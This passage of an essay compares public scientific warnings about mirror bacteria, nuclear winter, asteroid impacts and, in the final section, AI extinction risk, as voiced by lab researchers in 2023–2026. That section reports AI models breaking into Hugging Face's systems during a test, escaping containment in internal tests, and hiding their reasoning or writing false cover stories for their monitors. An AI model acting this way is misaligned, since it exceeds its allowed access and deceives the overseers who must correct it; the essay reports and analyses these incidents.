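Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts both the danger and the timing. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he predicted that mirror bacteria would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage" and would survive poorly. Adamala and colleagues concede that the bacteria might feed less well, but think that escaping viruses and predators could make up for it. Smith adds that mirror bacteria would not need to take over to be dangerous. A person inhales about a million bacteria a day, so if 1% were mirror bacteria, the person would inhale 10,000 of them. But only some of the more common species reach 1%, so this example assumes that mirror bacteria do well.

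Ellington also compared the warning to "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road". The comparison is weak, because the authors could name few uses for mirror cells that chemists could not accomplish in other ways. A ban could still prevent discoveries that nobody has foreseen, which Smith admits is a real drawback.

His fear that regulators will also restrict useful research is harder to dismiss. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body and rarely provoke an immune response, so they could serve as long-lasting drugs. Glass said that he and his co-authors saw "absolutely no reason to prohibit this", and their article recommended no new restrictions on such drugs. But it did recommend preventing the production of certain major components of a mirror cell and considering whether to monitor purchases of some mirror-image materials. Either measure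 could hinder chemists who only want to make medicines, much as the American suspension of gain-of-function research in 2025 stopped many tuberculosis projects.

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes large mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research. Zhu has an interest in continuing his work, but he also knows better than most people how difficult the chemistry is.

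A more specific objection is that some carbohydrates, called glycans, already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, including on germs, and the immune system can recognise both. Some mirror bacteria might therefore be easier to detect than the authors feared. Their general reply is that detecting bacteria in one way may not be enough to stop them, since people with a single broken immune pathway can die of common infections. Researchers could test how much the glycans would help by experimenting with mirror molecules, without making a mirror cell.

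### Support without binding rules

Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting on mirror life in January 2025. The next month, nearly 100 people at the fiftieth-anniversary Asilomar meeting signed a statement that mirror life should not be created if the risks are as bad as they seem. The case against mirror life also reached the US National Academies (2025), where a summary slide from April concludes that "Mirror life should not be created". The slide omits the *Science* article's exception for compelling evidence that the danger was not extraordinary.

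Conferences followed in Paris in June and Manchester in September. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety also endorsed the original article's recommendations that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. Its endorsement is better evidence than another signature on the article, because the commission routinely assesses biological hazards. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charities announced they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a brief on the risks.

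None of this legally prevents anyone from trying to build mirror bacteria. In July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses and few people outside specialist circles had heard of the problem. The warning had quickly changed what scientists and funders said they would do, but had produced little law.

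### Where to stop

The main dispute in 2026 is whether to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome is not dangerous by itself, because it cannot reproduce or evolve. Adamala and others would stop before anyone makes a working one, because they think the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce medicines more efficiently than chemists can. The two sides disagree about how hard the remaining steps would be, and Smith told 80,000 Hours that nobody really knows.

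The precaution rule from the recombinant DNA case helps explain why people who agree about mirror cells can disagree about ribosomes. Under that rule, a restriction is worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds C/(kL). Suppose L, the harm a real danger would cause if nobody restricted the work, is 1,000.

| Restriction | Cost (C) | Fraction of harm prevented (k) | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
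| No mirror cells | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| No mirror ribosomes | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |

With these invented figures, someone who thinks the danger is 5% likely to be real should support a ban on mirror cells but oppose one on mirror ribosomes. If the ribosome turns out to be the last big obstacle, k rises to perhaps 0.5 and the threshold for banning mirror ribosomes falls to 2%, so the same person should support both bans.

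Smith favours stopping well short of a mirror cell. He points to the editing of human embryos, where scientists had a norm against the final step but were free to develop everything leading up to it, and someone took that step anyway. A similar argument might eventually apply to building ordinary cells entirely from artificial parts, since the same methods could work for mirror cells. That is a much larger field, so restricting it would hold back more research.

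*Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by founding members of the American biosecurity board that reviewed the flu papers, proposes deciding such cases with questions first written for gain-of-function research. One question is whether the work addresses a problem that people must solve to protect humanity from a significant threat. Research into cheaper ways to manufacture drugs would rarely pass that test, so adopting the test would favour Adamala's side.

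### What the long lead time gave, and what it made harder

Esvelt's dinner with Relman took place almost three years before the group went public. If scientists could build mirror bacteria by late 2034, the earliest date the group thought likely, the private checking took about a fifth of the available time. If the cells are thirty years away, it took less than a tenth. The delay let the group find out whether immunologists and ecologists could refute its argument before the public heard it.

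Warning early also made it easier to stop, because no company or patient depended on mirror bacteria, whereas many companies depended on CFCs in 1974. The scientists who had most wanted to build mirror bacteria could give them up and continue with related work. Others can now prepare in case prevention fails. Standard genetic tests would miss mirror bacteria because the enzymes used in those tests cannot copy mirror DNA. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports on a possible way to detect them.

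Nobody can be sure how soon anyone could build mirror bacteria. In 2024 the authors estimated ten to 30 years, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) gave the same range almost two years later. Smith thinks most such estimates do not allow for advanced AI, although he expects slow trial and error in the laboratory to limit how much AI could help.

The drawback of warning so early is that nobody can test the danger directly. In the 1970s, biologists could feed mice living bacteria that carried a tumour virus's DNA and see whether the mice became infected. An equivalent test here would require making mirror bacteria, which the scientists who signed the warning want nobody to do. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be". According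 to the notes of the British expert meeting, many of the risks will remain unclear unless mirror life "comes into being".

Researchers can study some of the risk without building mirror bacteria, because an ordinary bacterium in mirror-image surroundings should behave as a mirror bacterium would in ordinary surroundings. Tests of this kind have shown that mirror compounds can poison ordinary bacteria, but only at higher concentrations than their natural counterparts usually reach in blood or the environment, so the natural compounds would probably not stop mirror bacteria. These tests cannot show how a whole immune system would respond, since nobody can build a mirror mouse. Many species of mirror bacteria are also possible, and evidence that one was harmless would not show that the others were.

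Smith argues for acting before there is proof because scientists can lift a pause if the danger turns out to be small, but cannot unlearn how to make the cells. This is a good reason to pause, especially when the known benefits are limited. But the *Science* article does not explain what would count as compelling evidence of safety. It should name the results that would justify lifting the pause or, if no permitted experiment could produce them, say that the pause is permanent in practice.

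## Nuclear winter and asteroid 1997 XF11: warnings later revised

Scientists can't run an experiment to find out what a nuclear war would do to the weather, just as they can't safely build a mirror bacterium to find out whether it would spread. In 1983 five American scientists used a computer model instead, and calculated that smoke from burning cities could chill whole continents to below freezing. One of them, the astronomer Carl Sagan, told the public eight weeks before their paper appeared. By 1986 other researchers had cut the predicted cooling by about two-thirds, and scientists still disagree about nuclear winter. In March 1998 another astronomer, Brian Marsden, announced that a large asteroid, 1997 XF11, might hit the Earth in 2028. His warning stood for about a day, and was based on a mistake that colleagues could have caught in an afternoon.

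### How burning cities could cool the Earth

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across many square kilometres, and burning plastic, oil and asphalt give off black soot. Rain usually washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises with that air. If it reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, it can stay there for years and cool the ground below.

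Suppose M grams of soot hang over each square metre of ground, and each gram blocks k square metres of light. The share of light from an overhead sun that gets through is about

e^(−kM)

For black soot, k is roughly 5 square metres per gram. If 150 million tonnes spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, M is about 0.6 grams per square metre and only 5% of the light gets through. With 5 million tonnes, about 90% gets through. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much soot the fires would make and how much would rise too high for rain to wash it out.

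Paul Crutzen, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Rowland and Molina, raised the possibility of nuclear winter with John Birks in 1982, in a special issue of the Swedish journal *Ambio*. According to *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post hostile to Sagan, the special issue "did little to evoke a mass response".

Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan then estimated the size of the effect in a study known as TTAPS, after their initials. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, sunlight at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal, and land temperatures fell from about 13°C to about −23°C within weeks. A 100-megaton attack on cities, using around 1% of the world's arsenals, also brought months of frost, because cities contain so much fuel.

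Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over dry land, with no oceans, winds or seasons. They knew the sea would keep nearby land warmer, and estimated in *Science* that the true cooling might be about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller on coasts. That correction raises the lowest temperature in the main case to about −12°C inland and 2°C on coasts.

### Eight weeks ahead of the journal

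Almost 100 scientists reviewed the findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, before the group made them public (Sagan 1983, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*). The organisers kept that meeting closed and announced the results at a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November. They had hired a public relations agency in April, according to *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical article in *Reason* magazine. Sagan's own article ran in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, the day before the conference. *Science* had accepted the paper by then, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, but did not print it until 23 December.

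Specialists had therefore checked the work before the public heard about it. But for eight weeks, outsiders who doubted the headlines could not look up the assumptions behind them.

The public also got a harsher version in Sagan's *Parade* article, *Nuclear Winter* (1983), which gave the main-case temperature as −25°C everywhere except narrow strips of coastline, without the 30% reduction for continental interiors. Sagan also argued that the superpowers had far more weapons than they needed to deter each other, since the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, he proposed cutting arsenals below the level that could set off a nuclear winter, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. This advice relied on the 100-megaton case, one of the least secure results in the paper.

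Sagan admitted that the calculations might be wrong. "Maybe we've all made some serious mistake," he said that October, but he added that he wouldn't want to bet his life on it (quoted in The World, 2016).

Critics soon attacked Sagan's motives. In March 1985 he told a House hearing that he would give a D to a Pentagon report on nuclear winter. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that he had heard no science from Sagan, only a "shallow, demagogic" statement about policy. Yet according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*, the Pentagon accepted in its report that a nuclear war could bring a civilisation-ending freeze. It rejected only the need to rethink strategy. Sagan wanted disarmament, so he had a reason to welcome the result, and Perle's job gave him a reason to resist its implications. Neither motive was evidence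 about how much soot a burning city makes.

### Estimates that fell and then rose

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model with winds, seasons and a warm ocean. In a 1986 article in *Foreign Affairs* they reported an average summer cooling of about 12°C over land in the northern middle latitudes, compared with roughly 35°C in TTAPS. They gave the original apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low level of probability", and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". But a 12°C drop in July would still ruin harvests, and they thought hunger far from the fighting remained a serious danger. In 1990 the TTAPS scientists lowered their estimate of average cooling to 10–20°C.

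Sagan made a clearer mistake in January 1991, during the Gulf War, when he warned on television that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise into the upper atmosphere and damage harvests across South Asia. Iraqi troops then set fire to more than 600 wells. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through the smoke that spring and found that it was less black than expected, stayed low and soon disappeared. It darkened and cooled the Gulf region but did not damage Asia's harvests. Sagan later listed the forecast among his errors in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

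The oil fires are weak evidence about a large nuclear war. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, and at that rate the wells would have taken four years to produce 5 million tonnes. But Sagan had predicted that the smoke would rise, and it didn't. Forest fires in western Canada in 2017 provided better evidence for rising smoke. As the sun heated the soot, the smoke climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres in two months, and satellites could still detect it more than eight months after the fires.

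Newer climate models track soot much higher into the atmosphere than the models of the 1980s did, and they predict longer cooling. Joshua Coupe and colleagues simulated 150 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United States and Russia, and found summer temperatures below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. The cooling begins within weeks and is worst two to three years after the war, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview written for a UN panel. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found much milder effects from a war between India and Pakistan, because most of the soot in their simulation stayed low in the atmosphere. Critics replied that the team had simulated a suburb with too little to burn.

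The latest American review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not resolve this dispute. Its committee found major uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the climate, and recommended running different models on the same cases. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) describes a June 2026 meeting where scientists discussed current models. In some of the cases with the most soot, the models produced more cooling than the last ice age. A UN panel is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

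### The hypothesis and the campaign

Sagan's hypothesis has held up better than his numbers. The physical mechanism is sound, and the main uncertainty is how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Dismissing nuclear winter as a false alarm in 1986 would have been premature, as it was to dismiss ozone depletion when estimates of it fell.

War could have come at any moment in 1983, so Sagan could not count on having time for further study. The possible harm was also so large that even a fairly small probability justified a public warning. But he would have lost almost nothing by waiting eight weeks for publication in *Science*, because no government could have cut its arsenal in that time. His critics would also have had to address the published assumptions from the first day.

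He could also have given the public a range, from a chill that ruins harvests to a deep freeze, and explained that even the mild end might starve people in countries at peace. The 1986 results would then have fallen within that range instead of seeming to refute his warning.

The campaign may have done some good. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research had influenced him, though arsenals shrank after 1986 for many other reasons. Sagan kept his post at Cornell. Members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him in 1992, but colleagues mostly blamed resentment of his fame as a populariser.

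### A one-day scare

Marsden ran the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects asteroid measurements from around the world. In early March 1998 he calculated that 1997 XF11, an asteroid one or two kilometres wide, would pass about 46,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth in October 2028. According to *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1999), on 11 March he sent astronomers a circular to encourage more observations, without asking any outside colleague to check his work. He also wrote a press note in which he called a collision "not entirely out of the question". Within half an hour he had sent the note to the American Astronomical Society's press officer, who emailed it to reporters. Astronomers calculated from Marsden's figures that the chance of impact was at least one in 1,000.

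Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), were sceptical. In 1992 Marsden had given a comet a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting the Earth, and Yeomans had shown that it would miss. This time they found within hours that the asteroid's chance of hitting was effectively zero. That evening two colleagues asked Marsden to send out the correction, but he refused. The next afternoon Eleanor Helin, also at JPL, found the asteroid on films from 1990. By the end of the day both groups had announced that it would miss by about 960,000 kilometres, and JPL published the result in *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998).

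Many journalists credited the old films with ending the scare. Chapman objects that the earlier measurements had already ruled out an impact, and the geometry supports this. Astronomers knew the asteroid's path well, but not how far along that path it would be. Its possible positions therefore formed a strip more than 1,000 times longer than it was wide, which passed close to the Earth without touching it. Similarly, someone who doesn't know when a train will come can still be sure that it won't hit a house beside the track. The one-in-1,000 estimate came from treating the strip as a circle with the Earth inside it.

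In *1997 XF11*, Marsden (1999) defended the announcement as "science working at its best", because astronomers found the 1990 images after his centre published where to look. He conceded that a 2028 impact would have needed highly unusual circumstances. But he later found that, based on the March data, an impact in 2037 or 2040 had been possible, with a chance of up to about one in 100,000. He was right that others had neglected the asteroid. But the possible 2028 impact was thirty years away, so he could have telephoned the few observers who might help, or called the asteroid "very interesting" without mentioning 2028.

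Chapman also faults Yeomans for telling colleagues "that's zero folks". Chodas's program put the chance of an impact below one in 10³⁰⁰, but another program had drawn the strip at right angles to its true direction. That error did not change the answer, but researchers make such errors far more often than once in 10³⁰⁰ calculations. Chapman considers it irresponsible to insist on odds smaller than about one in a billion. Ron Fouchier's estimate of one laboratory pandemic in 33 billion years had the same weakness.

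The false alarm cost no public money, though it embarrassed astronomers. "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!" was the *New York Post*'s headline.

### Checking first, and a scale from 0 to 10

*The 1997 XF11 Affair* (Chapman, 1998) reports that Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa could not fully check Marsden's result when he tried the morning after the announcement, because the public data stopped at 4 February. Marsden later released more data sooner, and other groups began to calculate close approaches routinely.

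In 1999 Milani found that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, had about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth. He asked colleagues to review his paper within two weeks and then posted it on his website without publicity. The editor of an internet newsletter found it and alleged a cover-up, so newspapers reported the risk anyway. Milani had avoided Marsden's mistake, but people who find a warning by accident may suspect that someone was hiding it.

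That June, astronomers meeting in Turin endorsed the Torino scale, a public scale devised by Richard Binzel of MIT. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. An asteroid scores 0 if it is too small, or too unlikely to hit, to deserve attention, and 10 if it is certain to cause a global catastrophe.

Formal thresholds came in 2017. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks dangerous asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that might deflect one. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets these conditions:

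| Action | Probability of impact | Size | Time until impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | No limit |
| Start planning on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Start planning a space mission | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG calls the 1% figure a compromise between "not being overly alarmist and not warning too late". Mission planning starts at a lower probability than planning on the ground because spacecraft take many years to prepare.

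Under the rule for warnings, a 12-metre asteroid with a 1.1% chance of impact would trigger a notice, but a one-kilometre asteroid with a 0.9% chance would not, although it could kill far more people. According to the threshold formula, F/(F + B), the required probability should fall as the possible harm grows. This inconsistency matters less than it might, because astronomers publish their calculations for both kinds of asteroid online, and the Torino scale takes size into account.

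### Why a probability rises before it collapses

Suppose astronomers know that an asteroid will cross a line 1,280,000 kilometres long and is equally likely to cross it at any point. The Earth is about 12,800 kilometres wide and lies somewhere on the line, so the chance of impact is 1%. Better measurements then halve the line. The chance of impact doubles to 2% if the Earth is still on the line and falls to zero if it isn't. The table shows the results for 1,000 such asteroids, ignoring cases in which the end of the line cuts across the Earth.

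| Length of the line | Asteroids that could still hit | Chance of impact for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,280,000 km | 1,000 | 1% |
| 640,000 km | 500 | 2% |
| 320,000 km | 250 | 4% |
| 160,000 km | 125 | 8% |
| 12,800 km | 10 | 100% |

Although 99% of these asteroids miss, half of them become more worrying before being ruled out. The forecasts are still accurate at every stage, because the number of asteroids not yet ruled out multiplied by their chance of impact is always 10. A rise from 1% to 2% therefore does not mean that the next measurement will probably bring another rise and then a collision.

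If the estimated probability of an impact is now p, the chance that the estimate ever rises to a higher value q is at most p/q. For an asteroid with an estimated impact probability of 1.3%, the chance that the estimate ever reaches 10% is at most 13%.

### The rules at work on 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile found asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Three centres in the United States and Italy independently put the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 at about 0.05%, and checked one another's results before posting them. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, found that the centres' first estimates differed by less than 20%. By mid-January, Davide Farnocchia of JPL thought the estimate would probably reach 1%, and told NASA's planetary defence office.

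The three centres agreed on 27 January that it had. NASA told its leaders and other American agencies the next day, and IAWN notified the United Nations on 29 January. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40–90 metres, and estimated that blast damage could reach 50 kilometres from the impact. It said the chance might rise to "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely drop below 1%. A week later IAWN (2025) decided to issue another notice if the chance rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view.

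JPL's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, while the other centres' estimates peaked at 2.8% and 2.3%. A full moon had just interrupted observations for about a week. Once astronomers could see the asteroid again, they needed some of the world's largest telescopes to follow it, as Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) describe in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*. The new measurements brought the chance below 1% within days. On 24 February, with the chance at 0.004%, IAWN gave the all-clear in its *Final Notification* (2025). In 2004, the estimated chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit Earth had similarly reached almost 3% before older images ruled out the collision.

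Reporters often asked why the impact probability kept changing. The European Space Agency advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact was also a 99% chance of a miss. One newspaper redrew a map of possible impact sites to include countries not on the original, but Borzych judged most coverage accurate.

The space agencies used judgment in applying their thresholds. Asteroid 2024 YR4 met SMPAG's conditions for planning a mission, but on 5 February the group decided to wait until the asteroid faded from view in about three months. The wait took up little of the nearly eight years left before the possible impact, and it avoided planning that turned out to be unnecessary.

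Astronomers might have ruled out an impact by the asteroid much sooner if they had alerted one another faster. Radar at Goldstone in California could have measured it only until about 29 December, and by then no one had confirmed that it rated 1 on the Torino scale. NASA has since tested automatic alerts to observatories at that level.

The range of possible positions moved off the Earth but still included the Moon, which covered about 2,600 kilometres of the line on which astronomers plot the 2032 encounter. The asteroid's estimated position was about 10,000 kilometres from the Moon, with a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres. Assuming a bell curve, that gives about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. In February 2026, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues used a space telescope to cut the standard deviation to 720 kilometres, which put the nearest point of impact 28 standard deviations from the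 estimated position (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). They also ruled out any collision with the Earth for the next hundred years.

### What makes a written threshold possible

Astronomers can write down a threshold mainly because they can calculate the probability of an impact. Gravity is well understood, and independent groups that use the same measurements get nearly the same answer. Astronomers also get frequent practice, since two or three asteroids a year reach level 1 on the Torino scale. For nuclear winter, nobody can calculate the chance of a war, and experts disagree about how much soot a war would produce.

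Astronomers can also predict when new observations will let them refine an asteroid warning. They knew that 2024 YR4 would be visible until about April 2025 and again in 2028, four years before the possible impact. They could therefore tell the public when to expect a better estimate, and officials could judge what they would lose by waiting for it.

A false alarm about an asteroid also causes little disruption, at least when the estimated chance of impact is 1%, because the first response is to point more telescopes at it. No company has to withdraw a product and no laboratory has to stop work. Nobody causes the danger, so no industry has a stake in denying it, and an attacker learns nothing useful from the announcement. Sagan's nuclear winter warning called into question the weapons on which two superpowers relied for their security, so even an agreed estimate of the cooling would not have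 settled what they should do.

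## Artificial intelligence: researchers' public warnings, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have warned since 2023 that artificial intelligence could kill everyone, although nobody can calculate the chance of this as astronomers can for an asteroid impact. The most widely read warnings of 2026 came from people who were building the technology or had recently stopped doing so.

Most of these researchers worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to behave as people want. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, not by writing its goals line by line, and a model can score well for reasons they did not intend. The researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would act against human interests and that nobody could stop it. Many expect superintelligence soon after AI learns to do AI research, because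 each generation of models could then help build a better one.

### From a pause letter to a call for a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 experts signed, according to Fortune (2023), including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. The signatories warned that labs were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. No leading lab paused. Most of the signatories were asking other people to stop, unlike the biologists who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, who had held back their own experiments.

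Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that award with Bengio, left Google in May 2023 and told the *New York Times* that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He had expected machines to take thirty to fifty years or longer to overtake people, but the latest chatbots, rather than a new experiment, had changed his mind.

Later that month the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. The statement included no probability, evidence or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Within six months Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded an institute to test models, now called the AI Security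 Institute. The statement probably helped, though the success of ChatGPT had already caught ministers' attention.

In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and thousands of others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely. They did not explain who would measure either. The labs carried on, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that on 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

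### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Revkin (2026) reprinted the whole thread in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press told him privately that they were afraid.

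Coxon gave readers little checkable evidence. The one event he named was from that July, when OpenAI's models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Otherwise he relied on conversations with colleagues. He had no misconduct to expose and was forecasting what competition would do. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with rivals, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he did not call the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it.

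The thread had more than 150 million views within two days. An article in Fortune (2026) criticized the thread for leaving people anxious and unsure what to do. This criticism is partly unfair, since Coxon proposed agreements between American labs to slow down together and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. But his one direct appeal was to lab researchers, and ordinary readers had nothing to act on.

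Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning spread when so many similar ones had not. In February Mrinank Sharma had also left Anthropic with a public letter, saying that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* criticised the letter for lacking specifics. Coxon named two companies and a deadline, and he wrote after a summer of alarming incidents. Unlike Sharma, he also had public support from people still working at Anthropic.

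### Colleagues who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in less than two hours that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, Marks also said that researchers can only nudge AI towards better behaviour and have no reliable way to align it.

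Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more replies. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said that he did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but that he found the pace of development terrifying.

These posts are good evidence for what Coxon said about private beliefs, because named people confirmed it at some risk to their careers. But they don't show how common the belief is. If 20 of a company's 5,000 employees agree in public, the other 4,980 may agree, disagree or have no opinion, and those who agree have the most reason to write. A July letter offers a broader sample, with more than 1,300 employees of several frontier labs asking for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. But someone could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

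Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon, and the attention led him to write *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He shared Coxon's fears but made narrower demands. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders verify their safety measures. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He also argued that companies could not safely agree among themselves to slow down, because they might break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from restricting output together.

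### A safety reporter quits, and Bengio tells others to follow

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that he had left the company. He wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wanted them to operate with the rigour of a nuclear power plant. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson objected that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

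Robinson had better evidence than Coxon for his main claim, because it was about how a company worked and he had spent three and a half years there. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's failure to keep its AI under control during testing. His argument does not depend on any probability of extinction. A company that learns from its failures needs each failure to be small enough to survive. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safeguards, and it had delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

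Five days later, Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained. He argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough because they sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had dismissed colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. This is unusually direct testimony about why an expert stayed quiet when nobody had threatened his funding.

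Bengio's advice to leave the labs is open to question. He conceded that employees have far more information than the public. Hubinger's post carried weight because he still worked at Anthropic, and if every worried researcher left, the labs would lose the people most likely to object. Bengio also stands to benefit, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that hopes to hire such researchers and had just received more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. Leaving probably does the most good when the researcher joins an organization with enough access to check on the labs. Benton was moving to one, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

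### The November report on unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some of the insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, some wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

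Two dozen sources are much better evidence than one, and some of their claims are specific enough that an outside expert with access could confirm or refute them. But the sources were anonymous, so readers could not judge how senior they were or what they had seen firsthand. The companies did not deny the difficulty. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

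### Incidents

In their public warnings, researchers mixed three kinds of claim that need different evidence: descriptions of what AI models had done, projections of trends, and personal estimates of the chance of disaster.

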